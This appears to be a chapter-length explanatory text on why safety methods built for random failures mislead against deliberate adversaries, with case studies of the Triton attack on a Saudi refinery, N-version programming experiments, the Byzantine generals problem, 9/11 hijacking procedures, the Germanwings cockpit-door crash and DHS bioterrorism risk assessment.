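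Disabling the safety system makes this accident a thousand times more likely but does not cause it. If an intruder secretly disabled it for nine weeks and did nothing else, the chance of the accident in that time would be about 1 in 600. According to a US government report quoted by SecurityWeek, the same was true of Triton. A degraded safety system does not disrupt a process that is running normally, but the damage could be great if other malware attacked the process at the same time.

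The calculated risk is lower if the plant has a layer of protection that no computer can reach. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure is high enough, whatever the software does. If the valve sticks once in 100 demands, an intruder who controls every computer has only about a 1 in 100 chance of bursting the vessel on each attempt. This holds only if the valve is large enough to relieve the pressure the intruder causes. Ladkin worried that it might not be if an intruder opened five feed valves at once.

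### Two shutdowns

The plant was Petro Rabigh, on the Red Sea coast. US prosecutors did not name it, but Hart Energy notes that the British government said the refinery was in Saudi Arabia and that earlier reports had identified it. E&E News gives a detailed public account, based partly on unpublished documents and anonymous interviews. The complex makes more than 5 million tons of petrochemicals a year. Its safety controllers were Triconex models, made by the French company Schneider Electric.

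Idaho National Laboratory's *TRITON Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) reconstructs the timeline. By May 2017 the intruders had entered the company's office network through a badly configured firewall, and from there they reached the safety system. On 2 June they accidentally shut down one controller, which halted the refinery. Schneider's specialists ran tests on site and took the controller to their laboratory, but found nothing very unusual. The refinery restarted after a week.

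At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, the safety system stopped the plant again. Control room staff saw nothing wrong on their screens or on the plant floor. This time the engineers searched more widely. They found odd traffic between the office network and computers that should have been isolated from it, and then the Triton files. At least six controllers were infected. The plant announced on 14 August that the problem was over.

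Idaho National Laboratory puts the lost revenue at about $938,000. That seems far too low for a complete ten-day shutdown, since E&E News reports annual company sales of more than $9 billion, or about $1 million an hour. The two accounts differ on how much of the complex stopped. The figure may be low because most of the complex kept running, or because the company sold from stock.

The June restart is the clearest case of people being misled by following a procedure meant for random failures. They tested the suspect part, found no continuing danger and resumed normal operation, which gave the intruders two more months. Analysts told E&E News that this was a missed opportunity. The laboratory counts 41 observable signs of the intrusion before the August shutdown, and rates 14 of them as relatively easy to notice.

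Both judgments benefit from hindsight. ICS-CERT's *HatMan*, the US government's report on the malware, called the compromise of a safety system "a nearly unprecedented feat", so an engineer in June had good reason to think a faulty controller was much more likely than an attack. Calling in intelligence specialists every time a plant stops would be unreasonable. A less demanding rule would be to keep investigating any unexplained shutdown, and to have somebody from outside the safety team check the network before the restart.

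The intruders also resisted attempts to remove them, which a random fault such as a worn bearing cannot do. They deleted traces of their tools when they realised that someone had noticed them. The plant changed its passwords and added login codes sent by text message, but the intruders had already altered some of the phone numbers on record so that they would receive the codes. The first team of investigators could not get them out, so the plant had to hire the American security company FireEye.

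Investigators first considered an insider. They then considered Iran because a group that private analysts tie to the Iranian government had also probed the plant's networks. In October 2018, FireEye publicly linked the intrusion to a Moscow research institute, the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics. FireEye said it had high confidence in the link but no specific evidence of who built the tool. It also said that employees could have acted without the institute's knowledge, though it considered this less plausible.

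A US grand jury indicted Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute, in June 2021, and the Department of Justice made the indictment public in March 2022. He faces two counts that carry up to 20 years in prison each and one that carries up to five. The indictment also alleges that between February and July 2018 the conspirators researched similar refineries in the United States and tried and failed to break into their owner's computers. No court has tested these allegations. They match FireEye's conclusion, but the prosecutors may have used the same evidence, so they may not be independent confirmation.

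### Three processors and one program

Inside each Triconex controller, three processors run the same program and vote on the result. If one breaks, the other two outvote it. Let each processor fail with probability $p$, independently of the others. The vote goes wrong only if at least two fail together, which has the probability

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

For $p = 1/100$ this is about 1 in 3,400, so the two extra processors reduce the chance of failure by a factor of more than thirty. They also let the controller keep working after one processor fails, whereas a controller with only one processor would either stop the plant or leave it unprotected.

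The vote gives little protection against common-cause failures. If the shared program contains a mistake, or somebody has maliciously changed it in all three processors, all three will produce the same wrong answer. Engineers load the program from one workstation, which corresponds to the stolen laptop in the three-barrier example.

However, the redundancy also exposed the attack. CircleID (2017) quotes FireEye's finding that the controllers shut the plant down when a check on the program code in the redundant processors failed. A defence against random corruption thus stopped an intruder who, according to one Schneider director, had unlimited resources, and there was no physical damage. The check did not have to establish why the processors disagreed, so it worked against a cause that its designers had probably not planned for. Safety engineers can fairly count this as a success for designs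 that stop when in doubt.

The two shutdowns show that the system could catch a flawed attack, but they don't provide a failure rate for the analyst's table. According to Security Affairs, FireEye concluded with moderate confidence that the intruders accidentally shut down the plant while developing a way to cause physical damage. People who spoke to E&E News also thought the intruders wanted to stay hidden and wait. A check that compares three copies can detect a difference between them, but not an error that all three share. The intruders could learn from each shutdown and correct their software to pass the check, whereas a hardware fault doesn't adapt.

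Stopping a plant also carries risks. The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, happened while operators were restarting a unit. An intruder who could only cause shutdowns could still expose workers to repeated restarts.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Identical programs share their mistakes, so an obvious remedy is to have several teams each write a program to the same specification. In this approach, called N-version programming, the programs run side by side and the system uses the majority result. Airbus used two different programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed for too long. Swedish railways used two programs for signalling around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red if their outputs differed.

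The expected gain depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The organisers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the experiment, and then all 27 ran on the same million test cases. Another version, which had already passed several million tests, supplied the correct answers.

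Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But in 1,255 of the million cases, at least two programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, only about 126 such cases would be expected. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independent failures at the 99 percent confidence level.

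The students had made some of the same mistakes without any contact with each other. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can do this by treating one point as the corner of an angle and measuring the angle. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs, and students at different universities made the same ones. Knight and Leveson suggest that people go wrong in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others.

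The published counts also show that voting still helped. An average version failed on about 702 of the million cases, while at least two of three randomly chosen versions failed together in about 37 cases on average. Voting therefore made the program about 19 times as reliable. If the versions had failed independently, they would have failed together in only about one case, so an engineer who assumed independence would have promised an improvement of more than 600 times.

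Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The original paper acknowledges that the experiment covered one problem and fairly short programs, written mostly by people with little professional experience. It also says that the method may still work if engineers allow for shared errors. One programmer had experience at two large American laboratories, but that programmer's version also shared several faults with others.

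Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption that program versions fail independently when a system needs very high reliability. N-version programming was also expensive for a long time, since every version costs about as much as the first. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are trying it again now that language models write programs cheaply. Having more versions at a lower price still does not make their mistakes independent.

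Even the figure of 37 in a million applies only to random inputs. An opponent who finds one input on which two of the three programs fail can use it every time. Using different programs makes such an input harder to find, because a flaw in one may not exist in the others. But different programs would have given Petro Rabigh less protection if the same workstation could rewrite them all.

### Why one traitor requires four generals

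Voting also assumes that every voter has the same information. The shuttle computers disagreed in 2008 because a cracked diode made one box's signals look different to each computer. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease worked out how many participants are needed to overcome such a fault. In their problem, a commanding general sends an order to his lieutenants, and some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. All loyal lieutenants must carry out the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

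Three generals cannot guarantee that the loyal ones will act together if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the commander orders the first lieutenant to attack, but the second lieutenant tells him that the commander ordered a retreat. The first lieutenant cannot tell whether the second is lying or the commander sent them different orders. He has to obey the commander, who may be loyal. But if the commander is the traitor, the second lieutenant follows the same reasoning and retreats, so one loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats.

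With a fourth general, each lieutenant can tell the others what order he heard and then follow the majority. A treacherous commander might tell two lieutenants to attack and the third to retreat.

| Lieutenant | Order from the commander | Reports from the other two | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | attack | attack, retreat | attack |
| Second | attack | attack, retreat | attack |
| Third | retreat | attack, attack | attack |

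All three end up with the same list and make the same decision. If a lieutenant is the traitor instead, each loyal lieutenant hears the true order from both the commander and the other loyal lieutenant, which outweighs one lie. Surviving $m$ traitors takes at least $3m + 1$ generals, so four for one traitor and seven for two. If $3m$ were enough, three generals could each play the part of $m$ of them and so withstand one traitor, which three generals cannot do.

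This limit applies when a traitor can change the messages he passes on. If the generals sign their orders and nobody can forge a signature, agreement is possible with any number of traitors. The second lieutenant can no longer invent an order to retreat, and a commander who signs two different orders exposes himself. Lamport and colleagues note that multiplying the message by a secret number is a good enough signature against a random malfunction, but that guarding against "malicious intelligence" requires a cryptographic one, as guarding against Eve did on Alice's line to Bob.

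The algorithm works whatever the traitors do, even if they plan together, so it belongs partly to security as well as safety. But somebody has to choose $m$. Four computers of different designs in separate locked rooms may justify the assumption that an intruder will capture only one. If the computers are identical and on the same network, an intruder who captures one will probably capture the rest, and then no number of computers is enough.

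### Turning the key

The simplest fix at Petro Rabigh was to use the physical key switch on the front of each controller, because the intruders could overwrite only the controllers that someone had left in "program" mode. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised plants to remove the key and store it securely, and to have an alarm appear on the operators' screens whenever a controller is in program mode. It also recommended isolating the safety network and never connecting a laptop from another network to it without cleaning the laptop first. Using the key requires almost nothing beyond an engineer walking to the cabinet for every change to the program. Isolation is more disruptive, because plants connect these networks to monitor and maintain equipment remotely.

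The industry's standards had begun to cover malicious acts before the attack. Since 2010, IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has advised analysing security threats if malicious action is reasonably foreseeable. IEC 61511, which applies the same principles to chemical plants and similar sites, has required a security risk assessment since its 2016 edition. The assessment must identify threats to the safety system, their possible consequences and any further protection the system needs, from design to maintenance.

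This requirement repairs part of the layer-of-protection analysis, but it does not provide a new number to multiply, because no record of attacks is long enough to show that a safety system will resist an intruder 999 times in 1,000. The analyst can instead check whether somebody on the network could bring about each cause in the table or disable each layer. If they could bring about the cause of a serious accident and disable every layer against it, the plant needs something that software cannot change, such as a relief valve or the mechanical speed limiter that Leveson proposed for the Iranian centrifuges.

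Netkachova and Bloomfield warn that security controls weaken as attackers and technology improve, which may shorten the useful life of installed equipment. This conflicts with the usual thinking of safety engineers, who normally trust a controller more after it has worked for twenty years.

Intruders have remained interested in such sites. In *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the FBI warned that the institute in Moscow was still targeting energy companies. Energy Connects' *Russian Hacker Pleads Guilty in Oil and Gas Facility Attacks* describes a criminal group that, according to US prosecutors, got into a Ukrainian natural gas facility in September 2025. One member expected about $60,000 for cutting off all of Ukraine's electricity for three days, but it is unclear whether he caused any outage.

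Triton's designers wanted the safety controllers to appear to work normally, so that nobody would have a reason to replace them. The intruders who attacked energy sites in Poland on 29 December 2025 set out to wreck equipment, and engineers can see that wrecked equipment needs replacing. They attacked more than 30 wind and solar farms and a large heat and power plant. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, reported that the damaged equipment included protection relays, which disconnect part of an electrical network when a fault makes the current dangerous. The grid operator lost contact with the farms, but the farms continued to produce electricity.

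## The hijacking procedure of 2001 and the locked cockpit door

Before 11 September 2001, American airlines, air traffic controllers and the military had an agreed procedure for hijackings. It failed because it was based on a wrong assumption about what the hijackers wanted. The main fix was a cockpit door designed to resist forced entry, but in 2015 such a door helped a pilot deliberately crash the aircraft he was flying by keeping the captain locked out.

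### Cooperate, delay, land

The Federal Aviation Administration taught airline crews to treat a hijacking as a negotiation. Crews were to go along with the hijackers' demands, stall, and land the aircraft so that police or soldiers could take over. *We Have Some Planes*, the opening chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, adds that flight attendants were trained mainly to communicate with the pilots.

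Controllers and the military had a matching plan. The pilot would report the hijacking by radio or by setting the code 7500 on the transponder, the device that transmits an aircraft's identity and altitude. The controller's supervisors would pass the report up to FAA headquarters, where a coordinator would ask the Pentagon for a fighter. The Pentagon's command centre would seek approval from the office of the Secretary of Defense, and the order would go down through NORAD, the American and Canadian command that defends the continent's airspace. The fighter would follow discreetly, five miles behind the airliner, to watch where it went and help with search and rescue, but the plan did not include intercepting it.

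The procedure fitted the record of earlier hijackings. Between 1968 and 1972 hijackers seized or tried to seize well over 100 American aircraft, and most of them wanted a ride to Cuba or a ransom. In September 1970 Palestinian hijackers took several airliners within days, most of them to a desert airstrip in Jordan. They took the passengers off, blew up the aircraft, and later released the passengers. But a fight in the air could easily kill everyone on board.

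A rough calculation shows how strong the case for cooperation was. Suppose there are 100 people on board. If they cooperate, an ordinary hijacking costs one life on average, but hijackers who mean to crash the aircraft kill all 100. If they fight, they lose 20 lives on average, whatever the hijackers want. With $s$ for the probability that the hijackers mean to crash, cooperation is better as long as

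$$100s + 1(1-s) < 20, \quad\text{or}\quad s < \frac{19}{99} \approx 0.19.$$

These numbers are invented. If a crash would also kill 1,000 people on the ground, the threshold falls to about 1.7 percent, or one hijacking in 58. Even with that lower threshold, cooperating would have seemed safe after more than 100 hijackings by people who wanted to survive.

But a group that knows crews will cooperate can plan an attack that relies on their cooperation, and for that group $s$ is close to one. A warning came in December 1994, when Algerian militants seized an Air France airliner that French officials came to believe they meant to crash in Paris. Those hijackers needed the airline's pilots to fly. When the pilots landed at Marseille for fuel, commandos stormed the aircraft, so delaying and landing worked even against men who were probably ready to die. In 2001 each team included a trained pilot,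 so the crew had nothing to bargain with.

NORAD had also held exercises in which terrorists used aircraft as weapons. Its planners assumed the aircraft would come from abroad, which would leave time to identify them and send up fighters.

### Four flights

According to the Commission, the procedure was based on the assumptions that a hijacked aircraft would be easy to identify, that the hijackers would not try to hide it, that there would be time for requests to pass through the chain of command, and that the hijackers would not be on a suicide mission.

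| Flight | Hijackers attacked | Crashed | Air defence learned of the hijacking | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | about 8:14 | 8:46 | 8:37 | 9 minutes |
| United 175 | 8:42 to 8:46 | 9:03 | 9:03 | none |
| American 77 | 8:51 to 8:54 | 9:37 | after the crash | none |
| United 93 | 9:28 | 10:03 | 10:07 | none |

The hijackers turned off the transponders on three of the aircraft and changed the code on United 175. Controllers can still find an aircraft without a transponder from its radar echo, but the echo does not show its identity or altitude. The Boston controller only realised that American 11 had been hijacked because one of the hijackers used the wrong channel when trying to speak to the passengers, and the controllers heard him.

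The controller in Indianapolis got no such help with American 77. When it vanished from his screen at 8:56, he knew nothing of events in New York and concluded that it had suffered a serious electrical or mechanical failure. Before that day this would have been a good guess, because an aircraft that lost its radio and transponder together had normally suffered a catastrophic breakdown or crashed. His centre asked the Air Force to look for a downed aircraft. A quirk of the radar software and poor coverage hid the aircraft's radar echo for eight minutes, and when it reappeared, the controller and two managers were looking west along the planned route. American 77 flew east towards Washington for 36 minutes without anyone detecting it.

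The chain of command took too long, so Boston's managers bypassed it and telephoned the air defence sector directly. This breach of procedure gave the military nine minutes of warning, the only warning it got all morning. Cleveland, which was tracking United 93, offered at 9:36 to call a nearby base. The FAA's national command centre replied that people much more senior had to decide. Thirteen minutes later the command centre raised the question with headquarters, where an official answered that everybody had just left the room. Headquarters knew about the hijacking for 29 minutes before the crash, but nobody there asked the military for help.

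More warning might have changed little. The fighters on alert at Otis, in Massachusetts, took seven minutes from the order to take-off, and their base was 153 miles from New York. If the sector had given the order the moment Boston called, they would have left the ground less than two minutes before American 11 hit the North Tower. Their pilots also had no authority to shoot down an airliner, which only the president or the Secretary of Defense could give. The procedure told fighters to follow a hijacked aircraft, and they would have had no plan for stopping one even if the telephone calls had been quicker.

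The FAA made things worse at 9:21 by wrongly telling the air defence sector that American 11 was still flying and heading for Washington. At 9:30 fighters took off from Langley, in Virginia, to intercept American 11, which had crashed about 43 minutes earlier. A confused flight plan sent them out over the ocean, and they were about 150 miles away when American 77 struck the Pentagon.

After the Pentagon was hit, Ben Sliney, the FAA's national operations manager, improvised an order that worked very well. He told every aircraft in the country to land at the nearest airport, and about 4,500 did so without incident. The order didn't require anyone to know which aircraft the hijackers held or what they wanted. It could not make United 93 land, but it would have made any further hijacked aircraft easier to pick out. It was also very disruptive, which helps explain why nobody had given it before.

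### What the passengers of United 93 found out

The hijackers exploited the assumption about their aims. They announced that they were returning to the airport, told passengers to stay quiet, and claimed to have bombs, which the Commission believes were probably fake. Passengers at the back of American 11 thought someone in first class had fallen ill. On United 175, a man told his mother by phone that passengers were thinking of storming the cockpit, but the aircraft hit the South Tower about four minutes later.

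United 93 took off more than 25 minutes late, and its hijackers waited another 46 minutes before attacking. By then both towers were burning. At least ten passengers and two crew members exchanged information with people on the ground, and they discussed the attacks in New York in at least five calls. In the calculation, the news raised $s$ from a few percent to near certainty, and fighting became the better choice. One caller said the passengers voted on whether to fight. They attacked at 9:57, and about six minutes later the hijackers crashed the aircraft in a field in Pennsylvania, about 20 minutes' flying time from Washington.

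The pilots could have received the same information before the hijackers attacked. At 9:07 Boston asked the national command centre to tell aircraft in flight to secure their cockpits, but the Commission found no evidence that the centre did so. A United dispatcher, Ed Ballinger, began sending warnings on his own initiative at 9:19. He was responsible for 16 flights, so his message did not reach United 93 until 9:24. The captain, puzzled, asked him to confirm it, and the hijackers attacked two minutes later.

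The easiest fix was for people to know what had happened in 2001. A hijacker who promises a safe landing can no longer count on being believed, and since then passengers have often tackled people who threatened a flight.

### Who gets the last word at the door

In 2001, FAA rules already required crews to keep the cockpit door closed and locked in flight. The 9/11 Commission could not establish how the hijackers got into the cockpits, though they may have stabbed flight attendants to get a key. In January 2002, according to the FAA's *Installation and Operation of Flightdeck Installed Physical Secondary Barriers* (2023), the agency adopted standards for doors that resist intruders and small-arms fire. Other countries followed under international rules.

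A door that nobody can open from outside is dangerous if the pilots lose consciousness. The BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the French investigators' report on the Germanwings crash, explains how the Airbus A320 dealt with this. Normally a crew member enters a code on a keypad outside, a buzzer sounds for one second, and the pilots check a camera image before deciding whether to unlock the door. If they don't react, the door stays locked.

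There is also an emergency code that sounds the buzzer for 15 seconds and, if nobody in the cockpit responds, unlocks the door for five seconds. But a pilot can move a switch to "lock" at any time, which cancels the request and disables the keypad for five minutes. The pilot can repeat this any number of times.

The designers had good reason to include this override, because a hijacker might force a flight attendant to reveal the emergency code, and then only the pilots could keep him out. The designers assumed that pilots who did not respond were unconscious, and that anyone using the switch was a pilot who was awake and knew best whether to open the door. The door therefore gives the right result in three of the following four situations.

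| In the cockpit | Outside the door | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscious pilots | Crew with the emergency code | Nobody responds, and the door opens | Good |
| Healthy pilots | Hijacker with the emergency code | A pilot locks the door | Good |
| Healthy pilot | Dangerous pilot | The healthy pilot locks the door | Good |
| Dangerous pilot | Healthy pilot | The dangerous pilot locks the door | Disaster |

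The third case was in March 2012, on a JetBlue flight from New York to Las Vegas. The captain became incoherent and left the cockpit. The first officer brought in an off-duty captain to help, and when the sick captain tried to get back in with his code, passengers held him down until the aircraft landed. The fourth case involves the same code and the same switch, so no change to the electronics could distinguish it from the third without also using some information about the people.

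The fourth case had also happened before Germanwings. In November 2013, the autopilot of a Mozambican airliner over Namibia was set to descend to the ground while the captain was alone in the cockpit. The voice recorder picked up repeated knocking from people trying to get in. All 33 people on board died. The BEA says that a threat from inside the cockpit "was not fully considered" when the authorities wrote the rules for the doors or when they later refined them.

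### Germanwings 9525

On 24 March 2015 a Germanwings A320 left Barcelona for Düsseldorf with 150 people on board. At 9:30 UTC, soon after the plane reached its cruising altitude of 38,000 feet, the captain left the cockpit. About 30 seconds after the door closed, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet.

Four minutes after the captain left, he or someone else outside asked to come in, and the buzzer sounded for one second. The co-pilot did not open the door or respond to four calls on the cabin telephone, knocking, or radio calls from controllers. In the last two minutes somebody struck the door violently five times. A terrain warning sounded for 25 seconds, and at 9:41 the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing everyone on board.

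Two days later Euronews' *Cockpit lockout proves horrifying factor in Germanwings deaths* (2015) listed the unbreakable door and its locking button among the causes. However, the evidence that the co-pilot used the override is indirect. Investigators could not identify any movement of the lock switch on the recording, and the single buzz was most probably an ordinary request to enter. If somebody had later entered the emergency code on a working keypad, the buzzer would have sounded again. It never did, which fits the co-pilot having disabled the keypad, but would also fit if nobody tried the code. After the buzz he needed to move the switch only twice to keep everyone out until the crash.

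The co-pilot had waited until he was alone, and he may have rehearsed. On the flight to Barcelona that morning, while the captain was out of the cockpit, he had repeatedly selected an altitude of 100 feet without changing the aircraft's path. The aircraft transmitted these selections, but French controllers' screens did not yet display them. He was seriously ill, probably with psychotic depression, and one doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks earlier. For the door's designers, he was still an adversary in the technical sense, because he understood the defence and acted when the locked door would keep others out.

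Doctors who certify pilots had made an assumption much like the one in layer-of-protection analysis. Under the "1 percent rule", a pilot can fly in a crew of two if the chance of a disabling illness is no more than 1 percent a year. A year has nearly 10,000 hours, so this is about one chance in a million per hour. Only about a tenth of a flight is so critical that a sudden collapse is dangerous, and the other pilot is expected to fail to take over once in 100 such cases. The risk of a crash per hour is then

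$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}.$$

This works for a heart attack because the other pilot can take over, but a pilot who wants to crash can lock his colleague out. The BEA therefore suggests that the limit for such mental illness should be at least 100 times stricter, at 0.01 percent a year, though it doubts that screening can achieve this. Even that limit may be too high. A pilot who crashes deliberately chooses his moment, so the factor of one tenth no longer applies and the limit would have to be 0.001 percent a year.

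### Keeping intruders out and letting rescuers in

Any change that helps a rescuer overrule the person in the cockpit may also help an intruder. The BEA considered letting pilots open the door from outside with a fingerprint, or with a key they take when they leave. Either would probably have let the Germanwings captain back in. But a hijacker could wait for a pilot to come out and then force him to use his finger or hand over the key.

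After 2001, a team from the American government and industry judged that the safety risks of stronger doors were small compared with the threat of intruders. In 2016 the BEA still considered attacks from the cabin the greater threat, and it did not ask for a different door in any of its eleven recommendations. These dealt mainly with pilots' mental health, their fear of losing their income, and the confidentiality rules that kept doctors from warning anyone.

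That judgment is hard to check by counting. In Namibia and the Alps, 183 people died on flights where somebody was locked out of the cockpit. Nobody can count the hijackings that the doors have prevented, because a would-be hijacker who knows about the door may never try. The change in passengers' behaviour complicates the count further, because it also protects against hijackers but doesn't lock anyone out of the cockpit.

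The BEA's third idea was to move the reinforced door back so that the pilots have a lavatory on their side of it. The BEA dismissed all three ideas together, as harmful to security or as costing money for little benefit, which seems too quick for this one. A pilot could use the lavatory without passing through the door, so hijackers would have fewer chances to rush it, and a colleague could not lock him out. Passengers would have one lavatory fewer. A German government task force recommended studying such layouts for new aircraft. But they would not help against a pilot who acts while somebody is beside him. In 1994 the captain of a Royal Air Maroc flight deliberately flew into the ground although the co-pilot was in the cockpit, and 44 people died.

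### Two people in the cockpit

Airlines can change a procedure much faster than a door. On 27 March 2015, three days after the crash, Europe's aviation regulator EASA recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. When one pilot leaves, a flight attendant comes in. The attendant cannot fly the aircraft but can open the door, and having another person present may stop a pilot from attempting suicide. Airlines in many countries had long done this, and all German airlines soon adopted it.

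The objection to the rule was that it lets more people into the cockpit. Some airlines responded with extra security checks and kept temporary staff off the task. In July 2015 an EASA task force recommended keeping the rule and reviewing it after a year, while German pilots' and flight attendants' unions suggested it could be abolished. In 2016 EASA allowed airlines to drop the rule if their own risk assessment supported this. Lufthansa and other German airlines did so in 2017, arguing among other things that the changeover kept the cockpit door open for longer.

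The argument is logical, but there is little evidence for it. Neither EASA nor the FAA knew of any incident caused by a flight attendant in the cockpit. In two crashes less than 18 months apart, however, a second person inside could at least have opened the door. An attendant might not have dared to, or might have been overpowered, but on this record the rule looks worth keeping.

### A barrier for the moments when the door is open

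A locked cockpit door gives no protection while it is open, and pilots have to open it for meals and lavatory breaks. Since 2007 the FAA has required them to check the area outside first and follow an approved procedure. Flight attendants commonly block the way with a trolley. In 2018 Congress ordered that new airliners have a secondary barrier, sturdier than a trolley, which the crew closes before opening the cockpit door.

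The barrier only has to delay an attacker until someone can shut and lock the main door. Airways reports that it must hold for at least five seconds and let the crew see into the cabin. The FAA estimated that each one would cost $35,000. Unlike the fingerprint or the key, the barrier makes an attack harder without making rescue harder, because it is used only when the door is open. For the same reason, it offers no protection against a dangerous pilot. One airline already had a similar panel, which the BEA noted would not have prevented the Germanwings crash.

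Secondary cockpit barriers are simple devices, but progress on them was slow. Congress had wanted an order within a year, but the FAA didn't publish its rule until June 2023, and it gave manufacturers two more years. Pilots' unions had asked for one year and manufacturers for three. In May 2025 the airlines' trade group asked for another two years because, according to AirlineGeeks' *FAA Grants Delay for Secondary Flight Deck Barrier Rule*, the FAA had not yet certified any manufacturer's barrier. ALPA (2025), the largest American pilots' union, called the claim that airlines needed up to 24 months to develop crew training "grossly exaggerated". The FAA granted one year. In the meantime, crews kept using trolleys (Runway Girl Network, *US airlines get more time to install secondary cockpit barriers*).

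Some airlines then asked for still more time. JetBlue wanted another year for its Airbus A220s because Airbus had told it the barrier would not be ready, according to AVweb's *JetBlue Seeks FAA Extension Over A220 Cockpit Barrier Delay*. FlightGlobal reported a similar request from Horizon Air for its Embraer 175s. The FAA granted some limited exemptions but refused one that regional airlines sought for Embraer 170s and 175s.

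The requirement took effect on 25 August 2026, almost 25 years after the attacks. It covers only new aircraft, so an attacker can avoid the barrier by choosing an older aircraft. ALPA figures reported by Airways suggest that US airlines will receive a little over 150 aircraft with the barrier by the end of the year. The union wants the FAA to require it on the existing fleet as well.

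## Applying reactor risk methods to terrorism

Stronger cockpit doors dealt with one kind of attack. After September 2001, the US government also had to divide its money among attacks nobody had yet tried, including the release of many different germs. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes how the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS) turned to the national laboratories, which proposed a method engineers had developed to assess the risk of nuclear accidents.

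### From reactors to germs

In probabilistic risk assessment, an analyst estimates risk by multiplying the probability of each chain of events by its consequences. The analyst starts with a possible reactor failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and asks at each step what could happen next. The emergency pumps may or may not start, and the containment building may or may not hold. These branching paths form an event tree, and the analyst multiplies the probabilities along a path to get the probability of that path. Each probability can depend on earlier steps, so the analyst can account for a broken pipe that also floods the pumps.

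According to the National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* (2008), DHS said it based its work on studies for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The theory dates to a 1975 study widely known as the Rasmussen Report.

A shorter version for terrorism has three factors, usually called threat, vulnerability and consequence:

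$$\text{Risk} = P(\text{attack}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attack}) \times \text{consequence}$$

If experts put the chance of an attack on a port at 1 in 50 a year, the chance that an attack succeeds at 1 in 4, and the deaths from a successful attack at 2,000, the risk is 10 deaths a year. A planner can then compare the port's risk with a dam's, or the risk from terrorism with the risk from floods.

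Brown and Cox point out that the middle factor, an attacker's chance of success, depends on how long he decides to wait for a good moment. A patient attacker, like the intruder who waits for a day when the third barrier is down, may succeed far more often than the average suggests.

In 2004 a presidential directive ordered an assessment of biological threats every two years. DHS completed the first one in January 2006. It covered 28 agents, meaning germs and toxins that a terrorist might release, and its event tree had 17 stages. In 12 of them the terrorist makes a decision, including how often to attack, which of eight kinds of target to pick, which agent to use, and how to produce, dry and transport it. In the other five the authorities may intercept him or detect the release. The analysts treated all 17 stages as chance events, and experts supplied the probabilities.

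The full tree had about a billion paths. For each agent, the software drew 500 random versions of the tree and calculated the expected deaths. The main product was a chart ranking the 28 agents by risk, which officials could use to decide where to spend money on defence.

### The attacker's choice as an input

DHS asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the method. The Council's committee began work in August 2006. It called the method "adequate but incomplete" in its interim report, but was much harsher in its final report, published in September 2008. The Council recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected the faults.

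The committee objected mainly to how the analysts had represented the terrorist. It wrote that the probability that he would choose a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". The difference matters most when a planner uses the assessment to decide what to buy.

Suppose experts say that a terrorist has a 70 percent chance of choosing germ X, which would kill 10,000 people, and a 30 percent chance of choosing germ Y, which would kill 8,000. The expected loss from an attack is 9,400 deaths. A vaccine would reduce the deaths from X to 1,000. If the probabilities stay fixed, the expected loss falls to 3,100, so the vaccine seems to save 6,300 lives. But if the terrorist hears about the vaccine and switches to Y, 8,000 people die, and the vaccine saves only 1,400 lives. It may still be worth buying, but a planner who assumes fixed probabilities would overestimate its benefit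 more than fourfold.

Five members of the committee made a different argument in a commentary, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They imagined experts using the method before 11 September 2001. The experts would have assigned small probabilities to the World Trade Center as a target and to aircraft as the weapon. Multiplying these by the number of deaths would have given a very small risk, which officials would have dismissed.

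This argument is weaker than the committee's main one. An analyst can correctly assign a small probability to each plot and still find a serious danger by adding up many of them, such as a thousand plots with a probability of one in a thousand each. The main problem is that terrorists choose among plots partly by looking at the defences, as the 2001 hijackers did when they relied on crews to cooperate.

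The committee also objected to a stage in the tree for repeated attacks by the same group. It argued that after a first attack, every assumption in the assessment would change.

Another complaint was that DHS had divided every agent's risk by the total, so that the 28 averages added up to 1. A reader could see that one agent carried twice the risk of another, but not whether it might kill 20 people a year or 20,000. DHS (2008) replied that senior officials had asked for relative risk and that the division could be removed at the push of a button. That addresses what the software can do, but an official who has only the chart still cannot tell how much to spend on biological defence as a whole.

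### What DHS changed

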